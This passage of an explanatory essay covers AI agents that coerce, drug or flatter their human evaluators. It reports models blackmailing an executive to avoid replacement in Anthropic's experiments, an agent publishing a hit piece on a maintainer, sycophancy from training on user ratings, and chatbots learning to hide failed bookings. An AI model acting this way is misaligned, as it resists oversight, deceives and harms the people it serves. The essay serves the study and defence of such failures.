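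*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) discusses coercion under wireheading, in which an agent takes over its own reward. It calls wireheading particularly concerning when a person is in the reward loop, because the agent then has an incentive to coerce or harm that person. Everitt and Hutter distinguish coercing the person from seizing the reward signal, which is useful because encryption protects against seizure but not coercion.

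### When giving in is her best choice

Suppose the living-room robot has left the room untidy and is holding a record. Giving a false thumbs up would do the evaluator some harm c, mostly because the robot would go on neglecting the room. Losing the record would do her harm L. If she thinks the robot will carry out its threat with probability b, the expected harm from refusing is bL, so she does better to give in whenever bL is greater than c. For example, if L is 20 and c is 1, she should give in whenever b is above 5%, which includes the case where she is 90% sure that the robot is bluffing.

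This assumes that the record is safe once she gives the robot the reward it demands. If the robot might break the record anyway, b should be the difference that giving in makes. If it makes no difference, she has no reason to give in. An evaluator who expects a 30% chance of losing the record if she refuses and a 28% chance if she gives in should refuse, because giving in reduces the risk by only 2 percentage points.

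If she gives full reward every day, the robot's reward rises from the 0.68 a day of honest work to 1.00, while the room stays untidy. Hiding the dirt only weakened the robot's reason to improve, but the threat removes it, because the robot gains nothing from another tidy day when it gets full reward whatever the room looks like.

Whether the robot gains by making the threat depends on what happens if she refuses. If she would switch it off for good, it would earn nothing more, so the threat earns more than honest work only if she is more than 68% likely to give in. A robot that tidied the room every day would earn 0.95 by honest work, so it would need to be more than 95% sure that she would give in. But if she would go back to normal after a failed threat, the robot would lose almost nothing by trying. Everitt and Hutter's robot also gives her a reason not to switch it off, since it breaks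 records when the power drops or when anyone approaches.

### Threats that keep coming

An evaluator who considers each day separately presses thumbs up every evening, because losing 1 is better than losing 20. After a year she has lost 365 to protect a record worth 20. If the robot can threaten nothing else, she would do better to refuse on the first day, as long as she expects the threats to last more than 20 days.

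With a larger collection of 100 records, she would lose 2,000 by holding out until the robot had broken them all, as much as she would lose by giving in every day for about five and a half years. But the robot may stop before then if it learns that breaking records brings no reward. If she expects it to stop after three records, she would lose 60 by refusing, so refusing is better if the threats would otherwise last more than 60 days.

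The collection also makes the threat more believable. Breaking a record after she has refused brings the robot no reward that day, so she might doubt that it would do it. If it had only one, breaking it would also leave nothing to threaten. A robot with 100 can break one to make the next day's threat more convincing and still have 99 left. But an agent that counts only today's reward ignores that later benefit, so it has a reason to make threats but none to carry them out. An evaluator who knew the robot had such a short horizon could safely refuse, unless it had picked up the habit of breaking records in some other way.

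Giving in with reward does a further harm that paying money would not, because a reinforcement learner becomes more likely to repeat whatever preceded a reward. Each false thumbs up therefore also trains the robot to make threats. Suppose each one does 1 unit of harm, and giving in today leads on average to nine more threats that she also gives in to. Giving in today then does 10 units of harm in total, so she should do it only if she thinks the robot is more than 50% likely to break the record. She should therefore be most willing to refuse early in training, when the robot has not yet formed the habit and may be able to threaten only things of little value.

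### Refusing in advance

If the robot knew that the evaluator would never give in, it would gain nothing by threatening her. But she can't convince it of this just by announcing that she will refuse. Once the robot is holding the record, she still loses 20 if she refuses and 1 if she gives in, so a robot that understands her preferences will expect her to give in.

She can make the announcement believable by arranging to lose more if she gives in. Suppose she deposits something worth 30 to her with a friend, who will give it away if she ever rewards an untidy room under threat. She would now lose 31 by giving in, so she prefers to lose the record even if she is certain that the robot will break it. Any deposit worth more than 19 would be enough against a threat to one record. She could also hand over the decision, for instance by letting someone the robot can't reach control the remote on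 any day when it makes a threat.

Such a commitment deters the robot only if the robot learns of it before making the threat and chooses its actions by predicting their consequences. A robot that learns purely by trial and error has to experience refusals before it stops, and it may break a record each time she refuses. The robot may also have committed itself first, by setting up a mechanism that automatically breaks a record after every thumbs down. Her deposit then comes too late to deter it, and she will lose either the record or the deposit.

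A commitment holds only against threats up to the size she planned for. If the robot threatens the whole collection at once, she stands to lose 2,000, and the deposit of 30 keeps her from giving in only if she thinks the chance that the robot will act is below about 1.6%. If it threatens a person, almost any deposit could be too small. She may not want a commitment that would hold against such a threat, because someone's safety matters far more than a false thumbs up.

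She also has to decide how to grade the room when she refuses a threat. If she ignores the threat and grades as usual, a robot that tidies and threatens still averages 0.68, so it loses nothing by threatening her. If she gives a thumbs down on any day with a threat, the robot loses that day's reward. But she may also punish an honest robot that warns her a shelf of records is about to fall, if the warning sounds like a threat. Punishment deters threats only as long as she keeps it up, and a large enough threat can make her stop.

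### More evaluators

With three evaluators and a majority vote, the robot has to intimidate two of them. If each has a 30% chance of giving in, independently of the others, the robot gets its majority about 22% of the time. At 80% each, it succeeds about 90% of the time, so the panel is easier to coerce than a single evaluator. Requiring all three to approve lowers those figures to about 3% and 51%, but it also reduces the reward for honest work. If each evaluator independently approves 95% of tidy rooms, all three approve only about 86% of them.

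Individual members may also give in more easily than someone who judges alone. Suppose the robot can see each vote and threatens each evaluator with the loss of her own record. Her vote changes the result only when the other two disagree, which happens half the time if each is as likely to give in as to refuse. The expected loss from a false vote is therefore only 0.5, while refusing still risks the full loss of 20, so her threshold for giving in falls from 5% to 2.5%.

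A secret ballot removes this effect. If the robot sees only the result, it can threaten to break everyone's records if the panel withholds the reward, but it can't single out the people who refused. Each evaluator's vote then changes the outcome only when the other two disagree, and in that case it decides both whether the robot gets the false reward and whether it breaks the records, so her threshold returns to 5%. A single evaluator can't hide her vote, because the reward the robot receives shows which button she pressed.

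These probabilities also assume that the evaluators decide independently. They may not if the robot threatens something they all depend on, such as the building's heating, or if one person giving in discourages the others from resisting.

### Threats that nobody states

A threat can work without the robot announcing it. Suppose the robot also cooks the evaluator's dinner, and she notices that dinner tends to be missing after a thumbs down, though the robot never mentions it. Missing dinner makes her worse off by 4. If she thinks a thumbs down raises the chance of that by 30 percentage points, giving one makes her worse off by 1.2 on average, which is more than a false thumbs up would. She therefore gives in for the same reason as before.

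The robot could learn this pattern without planning to intimidate her. If its rewards rise after it responds to a thumbs down with poor service, a robot that takes later rewards into account can pick up the habit by trial and error. The evaluator could also imagine the pattern and give in to a threat that doesn't exist. The more she relies on the robot, the less likely the loss has to be before she gives in. Her threshold is a 25% chance of a loss of 4, but it falls to 5% if a day without the robot's help would be a loss of 20.

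Commitments are harder to use against implied threats. The friend who holds the evaluator's deposit has no message to point to and may not be able to tell whether she gave a false thumbs up out of fear or by mistake. An auditor could ask her to record privately what the room deserved before she presses the button, then check whether her reward matched her judgement. Inspecting the room alone could not show whether a wrong reward came from pressure.

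The auditor can test whether the robot withholds dinner in response to a thumbs down by looking at tidy days when the evaluator gave one by accident. Comparing dinners after every thumbs up and thumbs down wouldn't settle the question, because a fault such as a weak battery might cause both an untidy room and a missing dinner. The evaluator gives an accidental thumbs down on 5% of tidy days, and the honest robot tidies on 70% of days, so a year contains about 13 such accidents. If dinner goes missing more often after those than after other tidy days, the thumbs down itself is probably the reason. Thirteen cases would be enough to reveal only a strong pattern.

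### Models that resorted to blackmail

The best-known experiments on threats by AI models come from Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment* (2025). Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, gave each of 16 models from several developers the role of an email agent at a fictional company. The model learned from the company's emails that an executive named Kyle planned to replace it that day and was having an affair. The emails implied that colleagues had tried to change his mind, that the chief executive and the board were out of reach, and that his likely successors agreed with him. Anthropic designed these details to make blackmail look like the only way to stop the replacement. It never suggested blackmail in the instructions, but it did tell the model to think through its next steps.

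In the main version, the model also had a goal of serving American interests, which conflicted with the company's new direction. In another version, the model had no assigned goal, and the emails described the replacement as having the same priorities and better performance. Anthropic ran each version 100 times per model. These are the rates of blackmail for six of the 16:

| Model | Goal conflict and replacement | Replacement only |
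|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% | 73% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.6 | 87% | 63% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | 0% |
| Grok 3 Beta | 80% | 51% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 66% |

When Anthropic removed both the goal conflict and the threat of replacement, none of the 16 models blackmailed anyone. In the main version of the experiment, telling Claude Opus 4 not to use personal affairs as leverage reduced its blackmail rate from 96% to 37%.

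Some of the messages were open threats. Claude Opus 4 told the executive that his wife and the board would receive details of the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. In an earlier demonstration, Claude Sonnet 3.6 wrote only that Kyle had personal considerations that deserved careful thought, and noted in its written reasoning that this preserved plausible deniability. In one run, Sonnet 3.6 posed as an automated security system and emailed Kyle's wife about the affair. This was sabotage rather than a threat, because Kyle had no chance to prevent the harm by changing his decision.

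In these experiments, the models acted to avoid replacement or protect a goal, not to obtain reward. Nobody rewarded them for their work, and Kyle was not their evaluator. The results are therefore evidence only about whether these models could and would threaten a person to change that person's decision. They can't show that pursuing reward would lead a model to do the same, or that a real person would give in.

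Anthropic also acknowledges that the scenarios left the models few alternatives and put the incriminating facts conspicuously close together, which may have encouraged blackmail. In a separate version, Anthropic asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether it was in a test. The model resorted to blackmail in 55.1% of the runs where it said the situation was real and 6.5% of those where it said it was being evaluated. This is evidence that the model wasn't only playing along with an obvious test, although its stated reasoning may not reflect what drove its behavior.

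Anthropic now thinks the blackmail came mainly from pretraining, in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text, according to the company's *Teaching Claude why*. Another hypothesis was that badly chosen rewards during training had accidentally encouraged it. Anthropic also thinks that later safety training, which consisted mostly of ordinary chats without tools, failed to discourage the behavior. The longer technical version, *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), suggests that the model treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and behaved as it expected an AI in such a story to behave. In a related test of sabotage, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

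Anthropic reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has avoided blackmail entirely on this evaluation, and that Sonnet 4.5's rate was near zero. Anthropic had trained Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5, but not its other production models, on similar scenarios. Such training may not carry over to other situations. Kutasov and colleagues found that Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved far more often than Opus 4.5 in situations unlike those it had trained on. In experiments on Sonnet 4, they got equally good results on the evaluation by replacing the similar scenarios with a much smaller set of conversations in which the model advised users facing ethical dilemmas.

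Results for other developers' newer models are mixed. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) tried a blackmail scenario and a corporate espionage scenario on four models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and the models took the harmful action in none of the 48 responses. However, some blackmail responses were cut off before the model had finished refusing, and developers could have trained against the scenarios, which were already public. *TrustMI* (2026), which tests a way to adjust how much a model trusts its user, includes the blackmail scenario with a goal and a threat of replacement. With the adjustment set to zero, Qwen 3.5 27B, a model that anyone can download, took the harmful action in 76% of runs, while the other five models never did. The samples were small, so the true rate for Qwen could plausibly be between 57% and 89%, and the true rates for the others could be as high as 13%.

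In February 2026, an AI agent submitted code to matplotlib, a widely used program for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain matplotlib, rejected the code, and the agent published an article attacking him personally. Willison (2026) reports that the code offered a minor performance improvement, and that the agent replied to the rejection with a link to its article. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh describes the article as an attempt to shame him into accepting the code. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) also describes it as an attempt to coerce him into reversing his decision.

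Shambaugh controlled whether the project accepted the code, much as an evaluator controls a reward, but the agent wasn't seeking a training reward from him. It also harmed him after he had refused, without first giving him a way to avoid it. Such an attack can still put pressure on the next decision, just as one broken record makes the robot's next threat more believable. It is less clear how much the agent decided for itself, since its operator later came forward and may have influenced its behavior.

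## Drugs and other ways of changing the evaluator's judgement

Everitt and Hutter also imagine agents that change what the evaluator thinks their work deserves, which a threat does not do. One agent invents "hedonium", a drug that makes people happy and likely to approve of anything, and gives its supervisor unlimited access to it. Another uses subtle cues to implant false memories, so that its supervisor believes she still owes the agent a reward for something very good it once did.

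Everitt and Hutter compare this kind of influence to an agent reprogramming its reward function, for example by writing its own software update. An evaluator on hedonium can still see that the room is untidy, but this no longer determines which button she presses. The comparison is imperfect because a manufacturer can reinstall the original program, while nobody has a copy of the evaluator's earlier judgement to restore.

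The agent has no reason to protect the evaluator's judgement either. According to Everitt and Hutter, an agent that maximises its reward signal won't try to preserve its reward function, because any function that gives it a high total reward will do.

### Approval that ignores the room

Suppose that the evaluator, when on hedonium, presses thumbs up on 98% of days, whatever the state of the room. The robot then receives an average reward of 0.98 a day whether it tidies every day or never, compared with 0.68 for honest work. Its reward record therefore carries no information about the room.

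Like a drug, a threat that always works removes the robot's reason to tidy, but a coerced evaluator can complain, ask for help or commit herself to refusing. A drugged evaluator has no reason to complain because she sincerely approves, and she may defend the robot if someone wants to take it away. Her private record of what the room deserved would match the button she pressed, so the auditor would find no sign of coercion. Leaving a deposit with a friend wouldn't help much either, because she would assure him that the room deserved its thumbs up.

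The robot's gain depends on how long the change lasts. Suppose the robot loses a day's work and a day's reward with each dose. Drugging her then earns it more than an honest average of 0.68 if each dose lasts at least three days. A robot that tidied every day would earn 0.95 honestly, so it would gain only if a dose lasted at least 32 days. Everitt and Hutter similarly point out that, for programs, tampering with the reward signal affects only the reward at that moment, whereas changing the reward function may have a lasting effect.

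An agent with surgical skill could make the change permanent by operating on her brain. As with seizing the reward button, the agent benefits only if it looks far enough ahead for later reward to make up for what it loses in the meantime. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) proves a general version of this for a simple model in which an agent can switch a person, once and irreversibly, from one way of judging to another. If the average reward after the switch is higher than the best average available without it, an agent that looks far enough ahead will make the switch.

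False memories have a narrower effect. The evaluator keeps her standards and can still see a mess, but she presses thumbs up because she thinks she owes the robot for a good deed. One false memory may therefore produce only a few undeserved rewards before the robot has to invent another good deed. A diary or a photograph could also show that the memory is false, whereas no document could convince a woman on hedonium that she doesn't like the room. Everitt and Hutter count memory as part of the evaluator, though they note that it could have its own node in the graph.

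To detect a drug, an auditor could keep recordings of ten untidy rooms and ask the evaluator to grade them again from time to time. She normally misjudges 5% of rooms, so she would approve three or more of the ten only about 1% of the time. On hedonium, she would approve nearly all of them. This test wouldn't detect a false memory, because she would still grade the recordings by her old standards. It could also miss a drug that made her fond of the robot, unless she knew which rooms it had worked on.

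### What real substances do to trust and liking

Researchers have argued for more than twenty years about whether the hormone oxytocin makes people more trusting. The usual test is the trust game, in which a player decides how much money to pass to a stranger. The experimenter triples the money, and the stranger can return some of it or keep it all. In 2005, a team led by the economist Ernst Fehr reported that men passed more money after taking oxytocin than after taking a placebo.

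The finding has not held up as a general claim. *Oxytocin—a social peptide?*, a review of the field, reports that by 2015 six studies had failed to replicate it. Fehr then joined a much larger replication, which Declerck, Boone and colleagues describe in *Oxytocin and Trust*. They tested 677 men, giving half of them oxytocin and half a placebo. Some of the men never met, while others first sat together in groups of eight, much as in the original experiment. The researchers expected oxytocin to increase trust mainly among those who had met, but found no such effect. It did seem to make a difference among men who had not met anyone and had scored low on a questionnaire about trust two weeks earlier. The researchers had not predicted this and advised caution.

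Vogt, Bengart and colleagues have since tested directly whether oxytocin increases trust in men who are not very trusting. *Oxytocin increases trust in humans with a low disposition to trust* (2025) combined new data with an earlier sample of 219 low-trusting men and found a 16.9% increase in trust. The increase was about the same for the least trusting men as for those with somewhat higher but still low scores. The University of Zurich's *Oxytocin Selectively Boosts Trust*, which covers the version published in August 2026, reports that the 359 newly recruited men entrusted about 15% more money after oxytocin than after a placebo. The 15% figure is better evidence than the pooled 16.9% because the researchers had fixed their hypothesis in advance.

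Kroll and colleagues got a different result in another replication. They tested 211 people and merged the results with those of 321 from the study by Declerck and colleagues. They found no increase in trust in either set, and in the merged data any effect was too small to interest most laboratories. They also did not find that the effect depended on how trusting people were to begin with. Vogt and colleagues probably had more data on low-trusting men, since they recruited only them. Even if they are right, the effect is limited to some men in an anonymous game.

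A much larger effect of oxytocin disappeared when the experimenters no longer knew who had received it. *Failed Replication of Oxytocin Effects on Trust* (Lane, Mikolajczak and colleagues, 2015) revisited an experiment in which 60 men had answered intimate questions about their sex lives and put the answers in an envelope. An experimenter promised not to look, and each man could leave the envelope open, seal it, or seal and tape it. On a scale from 1 (taped) to 3 (open), men given oxytocin had averaged 2.53 and the others 1.23, a difference of 2.3 standard deviations, which is very large for a psychology experiment.

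The team ran two more studies in which neither the experimenters nor the participants knew who had received oxytocin. In one, 95 men wrote about the experimenters' flaws instead of their sex lives, and the averages were 2.13 with oxytocin and 2.19 without. In the other, 61 men answered the original questions, and the averages were 2.06 and 2.14. Lane and colleagues can't rule out that the first experimenter unintentionally treated the two groups differently, and that this caused the effect they had attributed to oxytocin.

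Some evidence suggests that drugs also affect how much people like each other. In *Drug-induced social connection*, people talked to one partner after taking MDMA (ecstasy) and to another after taking a placebo. They rated the partner they met on MDMA as warmer and more physically attractive. In a separate study with methamphetamine, a stimulant that raises dopamine levels, people also rated their partner as warmer. Judging from the statistics, each study had about twenty people or fewer, and the result for warmth on MDMA depended partly on which session came first.

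People who feel warmer towards someone may not treat them any differently. *No Evidence that MDMA-Induced Enhancement of Emotional Empathy Is Related to Peripheral Oxytocin Levels* found that neither MDMA nor oxytocin changed how people behaved in a game where they could repay or betray a partner's trust. In a 2013 experiment by Hysek and colleagues, however, people on MDMA, especially men, chose to give more to others. The newer study included both sexes but was too small to test them separately, so it could have missed an effect limited to men.

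None of these substances has an effect close to hedonium's. Suppose, generously, that a drug raised the evaluator's chance of approving any room by 15%, up to a maximum of 100%. She would approve every tidy room but still only about 6% of untidy ones, and the robot's average reward would rise from 0.68 to 0.72. Almost all of that gain would come from tidy days when she would otherwise have pressed thumbs down by accident. These figures are only an illustration, because the experiments measured money entrusted to strangers and impressions of new acquaintances, which are very different from approval of a visibly messy room.

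The experiments don't show that hedonium is impossible, though. They tested substances researchers had chosen beforehand and looked for average effects. An agent that could observe the rewards one person gave after each attempt could keep whatever worked on her and drop the rest. It might also combine a drug with flattery or a false account of its work.

Unlimited access to a real addictive drug could also make the evaluator dependent on the agent for her supply. She might then press thumbs up because she fears losing the drug, even though she still thinks the room is untidy. That would work like a threat, and her private record of what the room deserved would expose it.

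### Whether a happy evaluator has lost anything

Some people would say that an evaluator on hedonium has lost nothing, because she is happy, she likes the robot, and she can see the room as it is. She bought the robot so that it would please her, and it does. On this view, an outsider who calls her approval corrupt is putting his own taste in rooms above hers.

Everitt and Hutter cite Nozick's experience machine against deceiving the evaluator. The comparison applies less directly to hedonium, since the drugged evaluator may no longer want a tidy room. More relevant is another of Nozick's reasons for refusing the machine, that people also want to be a certain kind of person. An evaluator may want to be someone who notices what goes on in her own home and whose approval has to be earned. She would lose that on hedonium, however pleasant she found it.

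But the people who refuse Nozick's experience machine haven't plugged in yet. Someone who had been on hedonium for a year might refuse just as firmly to come off it. Nozick's argument gives a strong reason to doubt that happiness is all people want, but it doesn't explain why a refusal to start should outweigh a later refusal to stop.

In Everitt and Hutter's graph, the agent's action can change the evaluator, but no arrow leads from the action to her true preferences. The graph therefore assumes that her true preferences stay the same on hedonium and that her approval is a mistake about them. This is a natural description if she would be horrified once the drug wore off, but it is less convincing if the change lasts the rest of her life.

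### Choosing whose judgement counts

Carroll and colleagues drop the assumption that a person's preferences are fixed. In their model, a person's "cognitive state" includes everything that affects how they evaluate what the AI does, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each state has its own reward function, and the AI's actions can move the person from one state to another. In their terms, a situation is normatively ambiguous when no single way of acting is best according to all the reward functions the person could come to have. The designer must then decide which of these reward functions counts.

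In the paper's main example, an AI system can show conspiracy theories to a man named Bob. Bob would initially rate this at −100, but after seeing them once, he becomes a conspiracy theorist and rates each further showing at +100. If the system stops, he returns to his earlier state. The table applies the paper's eight objectives to Bob over three steps, where doing nothing is worth 0.

| Objective | Whose judgement counts | What the system does |
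|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Bob as he is at each step | Shows them: −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 |
| Final reward | Bob as he is at the end | Shows them: 3 × 100 = 300 |
| Initial reward | Bob as he was at the start | Nothing: showing them scores −300 |
| Natural shifts reward | Bob as he would have been without the system | Nothing: showing them scores −300 |
| Constrained real-time reward | Bob at each step, with all influence on him forbidden | Nothing: any showing would influence him |
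| Myopic reward | Bob now, counting only the next step | Nothing: one showing scores −100 |
| Privileged reward | Whichever Bob the designer considers right | Depends on the designer's choice |
| ParetoUD | Every possible Bob, compared with doing nothing | Nothing: the original Bob would be worse off |

The evaluator's remote control corresponds to real-time reward, because she judges each day by the standards she holds that day. If she starts to approve of everything, those rewards count as much as the ones she gave before. Carroll and colleagues also classify TAMER, Knox and colleagues' method for training agents with live human feedback, under real-time reward. Final reward gives the agent even more reason to change her, because her original objections don't count at all.

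In the living-room example, the agent would gain nothing by drugging the evaluator if everything were judged by her as she was before the drug, because she would still give an untidy room a thumbs down. Hibbard (2015) proposes something similar in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*. To prevent what he calls "corrupting the reward generator", he would evaluate outcomes at one time from the perspective of people at another. If people from before the brain operation do the judging, the agent can't raise its score by making its patient easier to please.

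Carroll and colleagues show that optimizing initial reward, which counts only the person's original judgement, can still go badly wrong. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system starts, it will keep showing him conspiracy theories and draw him back in if he loses interest. In another example, Derek's greatest ambition is to become a poet, so an assistant encourages him to write. Once he is a poet, he hates it and rates every further step at −10, but the assistant keeps encouraging him because only the judgement he had before trying it counts. So an agent can have reason to change people even when its objective ignores their new opinions, if the change is a side effect of what they originally wanted.

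Natural shifts reward allows people to change their minds in their own time, but it doesn't reward the system for helping them do better than that. It doesn't prevent Derek's misfortune either. A myopic system can also cause harm if its influence raises reward immediately. The paper's example is clickbait, which a user enjoys at first but which makes them distrust later recommendations.

The most cautious objective is ParetoUD, which Carroll and colleagues devised. It allows the system to act only if every version of the person would consider the result at least as good as if the system had done nothing. Among the policies that meet this condition, the system must choose one that can't be made better for one version without making it worse for another. ParetoUD rules out hedonium because the undrugged evaluator objects. But if the versions disagree enough, the system's only option may be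 to do nothing, and Carroll and colleagues suggest that designers then ask whether they should build the system at all.

### Teaching and treatment

The numbers used for Bob could also describe a child who hates her first music lesson and comes to love playing. The first lesson is worth −100 to her beforehand, and each later one is worth +100. The objectives that keep Bob away from conspiracy theories would also keep the child away from music. Carroll and colleagues say the same of their own example: changing the story can make the influence seem desirable while the mathematics stays the same. Distinguishing teaching and treatment from corruption therefore requires looking at how the change came about and what it did to the person.

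Good teaching often makes an evaluator better at telling good work from bad. Suppose the robot teaches her what to look for, and she then approves 99% of tidy rooms and 1% of untidy ones. The honest robot's average reward rises slightly, from 0.68 to 0.70, because she makes fewer mistakes. If she also learns to look behind the sofa, a robot that hides dirt there will earn less. By contrast, an evaluator on hedonium rewards tidy rooms no more often than untidy ones.

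However, a change in standards can be harmless even if it makes her less strict. Imagine an evaluator who cleans compulsively and can't sleep if there is a cup on the table. After successful therapy, she approves of rooms she would once have called untidy. The difference between her rewards for a spotless room and a lived-in one is now smaller, but she asked for the treatment and is glad she had it. Since she approves of the change both before and after, ParetoUD could allow it too.

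If an evaluator agrees to a treatment beforehand and understands what it will do to her, that is good evidence that the treatment is not corruption. An evaluator who asks for help with her anxiety hasn't agreed to a drug that makes her approve of everything, even if it also relieves the anxiety. But requiring such agreement would sometimes block help that a person needs. Carroll and colleagues describe a therapy chatbot trained on the initial preferences of a user named Charlie, who endorses his own unhealthy patterns of thought. The chatbot would encourage those patterns, even if Charlie would later have come to question them.

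People can also change their minds about which of their wishes should count. In another example from the paper, Alice asks her AI assistant to refuse future requests for unhealthy food, and later asks it to forget this and help her order fast food. She may have reconsidered on her own, or the assistant may have soothed her worries about her health, having been trained to maximise her future satisfaction and learned that she is easier to satisfy without them. Her second request would sound the same either way, and she might be equally happy with the meal, so an auditor would need a record of what the assistant told her between the two requests to find out whether it corrupted her judgement.

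Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their model can't directly represent what people want their future preferences to be. They suggest extending it so that a person can evaluate changes to her own preferences. An evaluator could then state in advance that she welcomes lessons in spotting dirt but not drugs that make her tolerate it. She can't anticipate every method, though, and the robot gets more reward whenever she becomes easier to please. If it advised her to get treatment, that would therefore be poor evidence that she needed it, and she would do better to ask a doctor the robot hadn't chosen.

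## What happens when systems are trained on people's ratings

The thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under a chatbot's answer are the nearest real counterpart to the evaluator's remote control. Nobody threatens or drugs the people who press them, but people may press thumbs up because an answer pleased them. A chatbot can therefore earn better ratings by agreeing with them or praising them more than they deserve. Researchers call this sycophancy.

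### The update OpenAI withdrew

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model behind its chatbot ChatGPT, on Friday 25 April 2025. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback and said that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

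In a longer account published on 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI reported that besides flattering people, the updated model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI trains its models on several weighted reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down presses, along with other changes, including some to memory and to how fresh the data was. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

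An invented example shows how changes that are harmless separately can be harmful together. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.6 on user ratings, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If user ratings have weight w and the main signal has weight 1 − w, the honest answer's total is 0.8 − 0.2w and the flattering answer's is 0.6 + 0.3w. The flattering answer scores higher once w passes 0.4. Suppose w starts at 0.3 and two separate changes each raise it by 0.06. Someone who tested either change alone would see the honest answer still score higher, but with both changes w is 0.42 and training favors flattery.

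OpenAI tested the update before releasing it. The results of its standard evaluations looked good, but none of the evaluations it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. It also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. OpenAI judges such tests by thumbs-up and thumbs-down presses, side-by-side preferences and how much people use the model. The test therefore relied partly on the same kind of rating that the update had added to training, so a model that had learned to please raters would probably pass it.

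The only warning came from testers who chatted with the model to form an impression of it. Some said its behavior felt slightly off, though they were more concerned about tone and style than sycophancy. OpenAI released the update anyway because users had responded well, and now calls this the wrong decision. It has since said it will block a release over problems like this even when A/B tests look good.

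OpenAI describes its explanation as an early assessment. Neither account gives the weights of the reward signals or reports retraining the model without the new one, so we don't know how much of the problem the thumbs data caused. Still, OpenAI had strong reason to avoid the embarrassment, so the case is good evidence that a developer can miss the problem even with several reward signals and several rounds of testing.

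### Whether people prefer to be flattered

OpenAI's explanation assumes that users sometimes rate agreeable answers more highly. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*. They first measured how often 11 AI models endorsed what a user had done, and found that on general requests for advice the models did so 47% more often than people. They also took 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and readers vote on who was in the wrong. Readers had decided against the writer in every post, but the models sided with the writer in 51% of them on average.

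The Decoder, a technology news site, gives an example from the study. Someone asked whether it had been all right to hang their rubbish on a tree in a park without bins. The top answer on Reddit explained that visitors to a park without bins are expected to take their rubbish home. GPT-4o praised the person's intention to clean up and blamed the park.

In the first of two experiments, 804 people read about a conflict in which the forum had blamed the person asking for advice. They imagined being that person and read an AI answer that either endorsed the person's behavior or agreed with the forum. In the second, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own over eight rounds with a model set up to be either sycophantic or not.

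People who got the sycophantic answers rated themselves as more in the right, by 2.04 points on a seven-point scale in the first experiment and 1.04 in the second. They were also less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship, by 1.45 and 0.49 points. Yet they rated the answers' quality 9% higher in both experiments, trusted the model more and were more inclined to use it again. The effects held regardless of people's personalities, their attitudes to AI, or whether the answer sounded human or machine-like.

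The researchers asked people what they intended to do but didn't check whether they later apologised. In the second experiment they also heard only one side of each conflict, so some of the people who became surer of themselves may have been right. The smaller effects in that experiment are probably closer to what happens in ordinary use, since people were discussing something they knew and cared about. Cheng and colleagues (2026) published the final version in *Science*. It has three experiments with 2,405 people in total and reaches the same conclusion.

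These results combine two problems that were separate in the living-room example. A flattering answer earned a better rating and also changed the rater's judgement of her own conduct. The change is far milder than the imagined drug's effect would be, but the model produced it with only a few sentences.

### How a small preference becomes a habit

Even a 9% difference in ratings can matter, because training repeats the comparison many times and each round starts from the result of the one before.

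Suppose a chatbot flatters people in 10% of its answers. Flattering answers get a thumbs up 66% of the time, and plain answers get one 60% of the time. After each round, the developer keeps the answers with a thumbs up and trains the chatbot to produce the same mix. Out of the first 100 answers, the developer keeps about 7 of the 10 flattering ones and 54 of the 90 plain ones, so the share of flattering answers rises only to about 11%. But the ratio of flattering to plain answers grows by 10% every round, and after 47 rounds the chatbot flatters people in more than 90% of its answers.

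The chatbot in this example doesn't need to know that anyone is rating it or predict how people will react, and its developer doesn't need to want flattery. The chatbot flatters people now and then by chance, and training makes this more common because high ratings tended to follow. So if a model's reasoning shows no plan to get high ratings, that is only weak evidence that its ratings reflect the quality of its answers, whether or not some models do plan for reward.

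Real training is more complicated. Other reward signals may penalise flattery, developers stop or adjust training, and people may tire of praise once they get it in every answer. In the example, flattery would stop spreading once it lost its advantage of six percentage points. Halving the advantage would roughly double the number of rounds, but the chatbot would still end up flattering people just as often.

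### Training on simulated users

To find out how far this process can go, researchers would have to train a model on users who reward harmful answers, which they could hardly do with real people. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) therefore used simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*.

The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its developer had already trained to avoid harmful answers. In most of the experiments, a second copy of the same model played the user and rated each answer from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations as a thumbs up and the worst-rated sixteenth as a thumbs down, trained the chatbot on both, and repeated the process with new conversations. They used about 128,000 opening situations, and the chatbot wrote only one or two replies in each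 conversation.

| Setting | What tended to earn high ratings | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style chat | Support for something harmful the user wanted to do, such as drinking or stealing | To encourage it, sometimes with practical advice |
| Booking a flight, hotel, event or restaurant | Not mentioning that the booking system had failed | To claim that the booking had worked, or to talk the user out of it |
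| Advice on a risky choice | A user who had taken the risk and enjoyed it | To leave out the drawbacks, so that more users took the risk |
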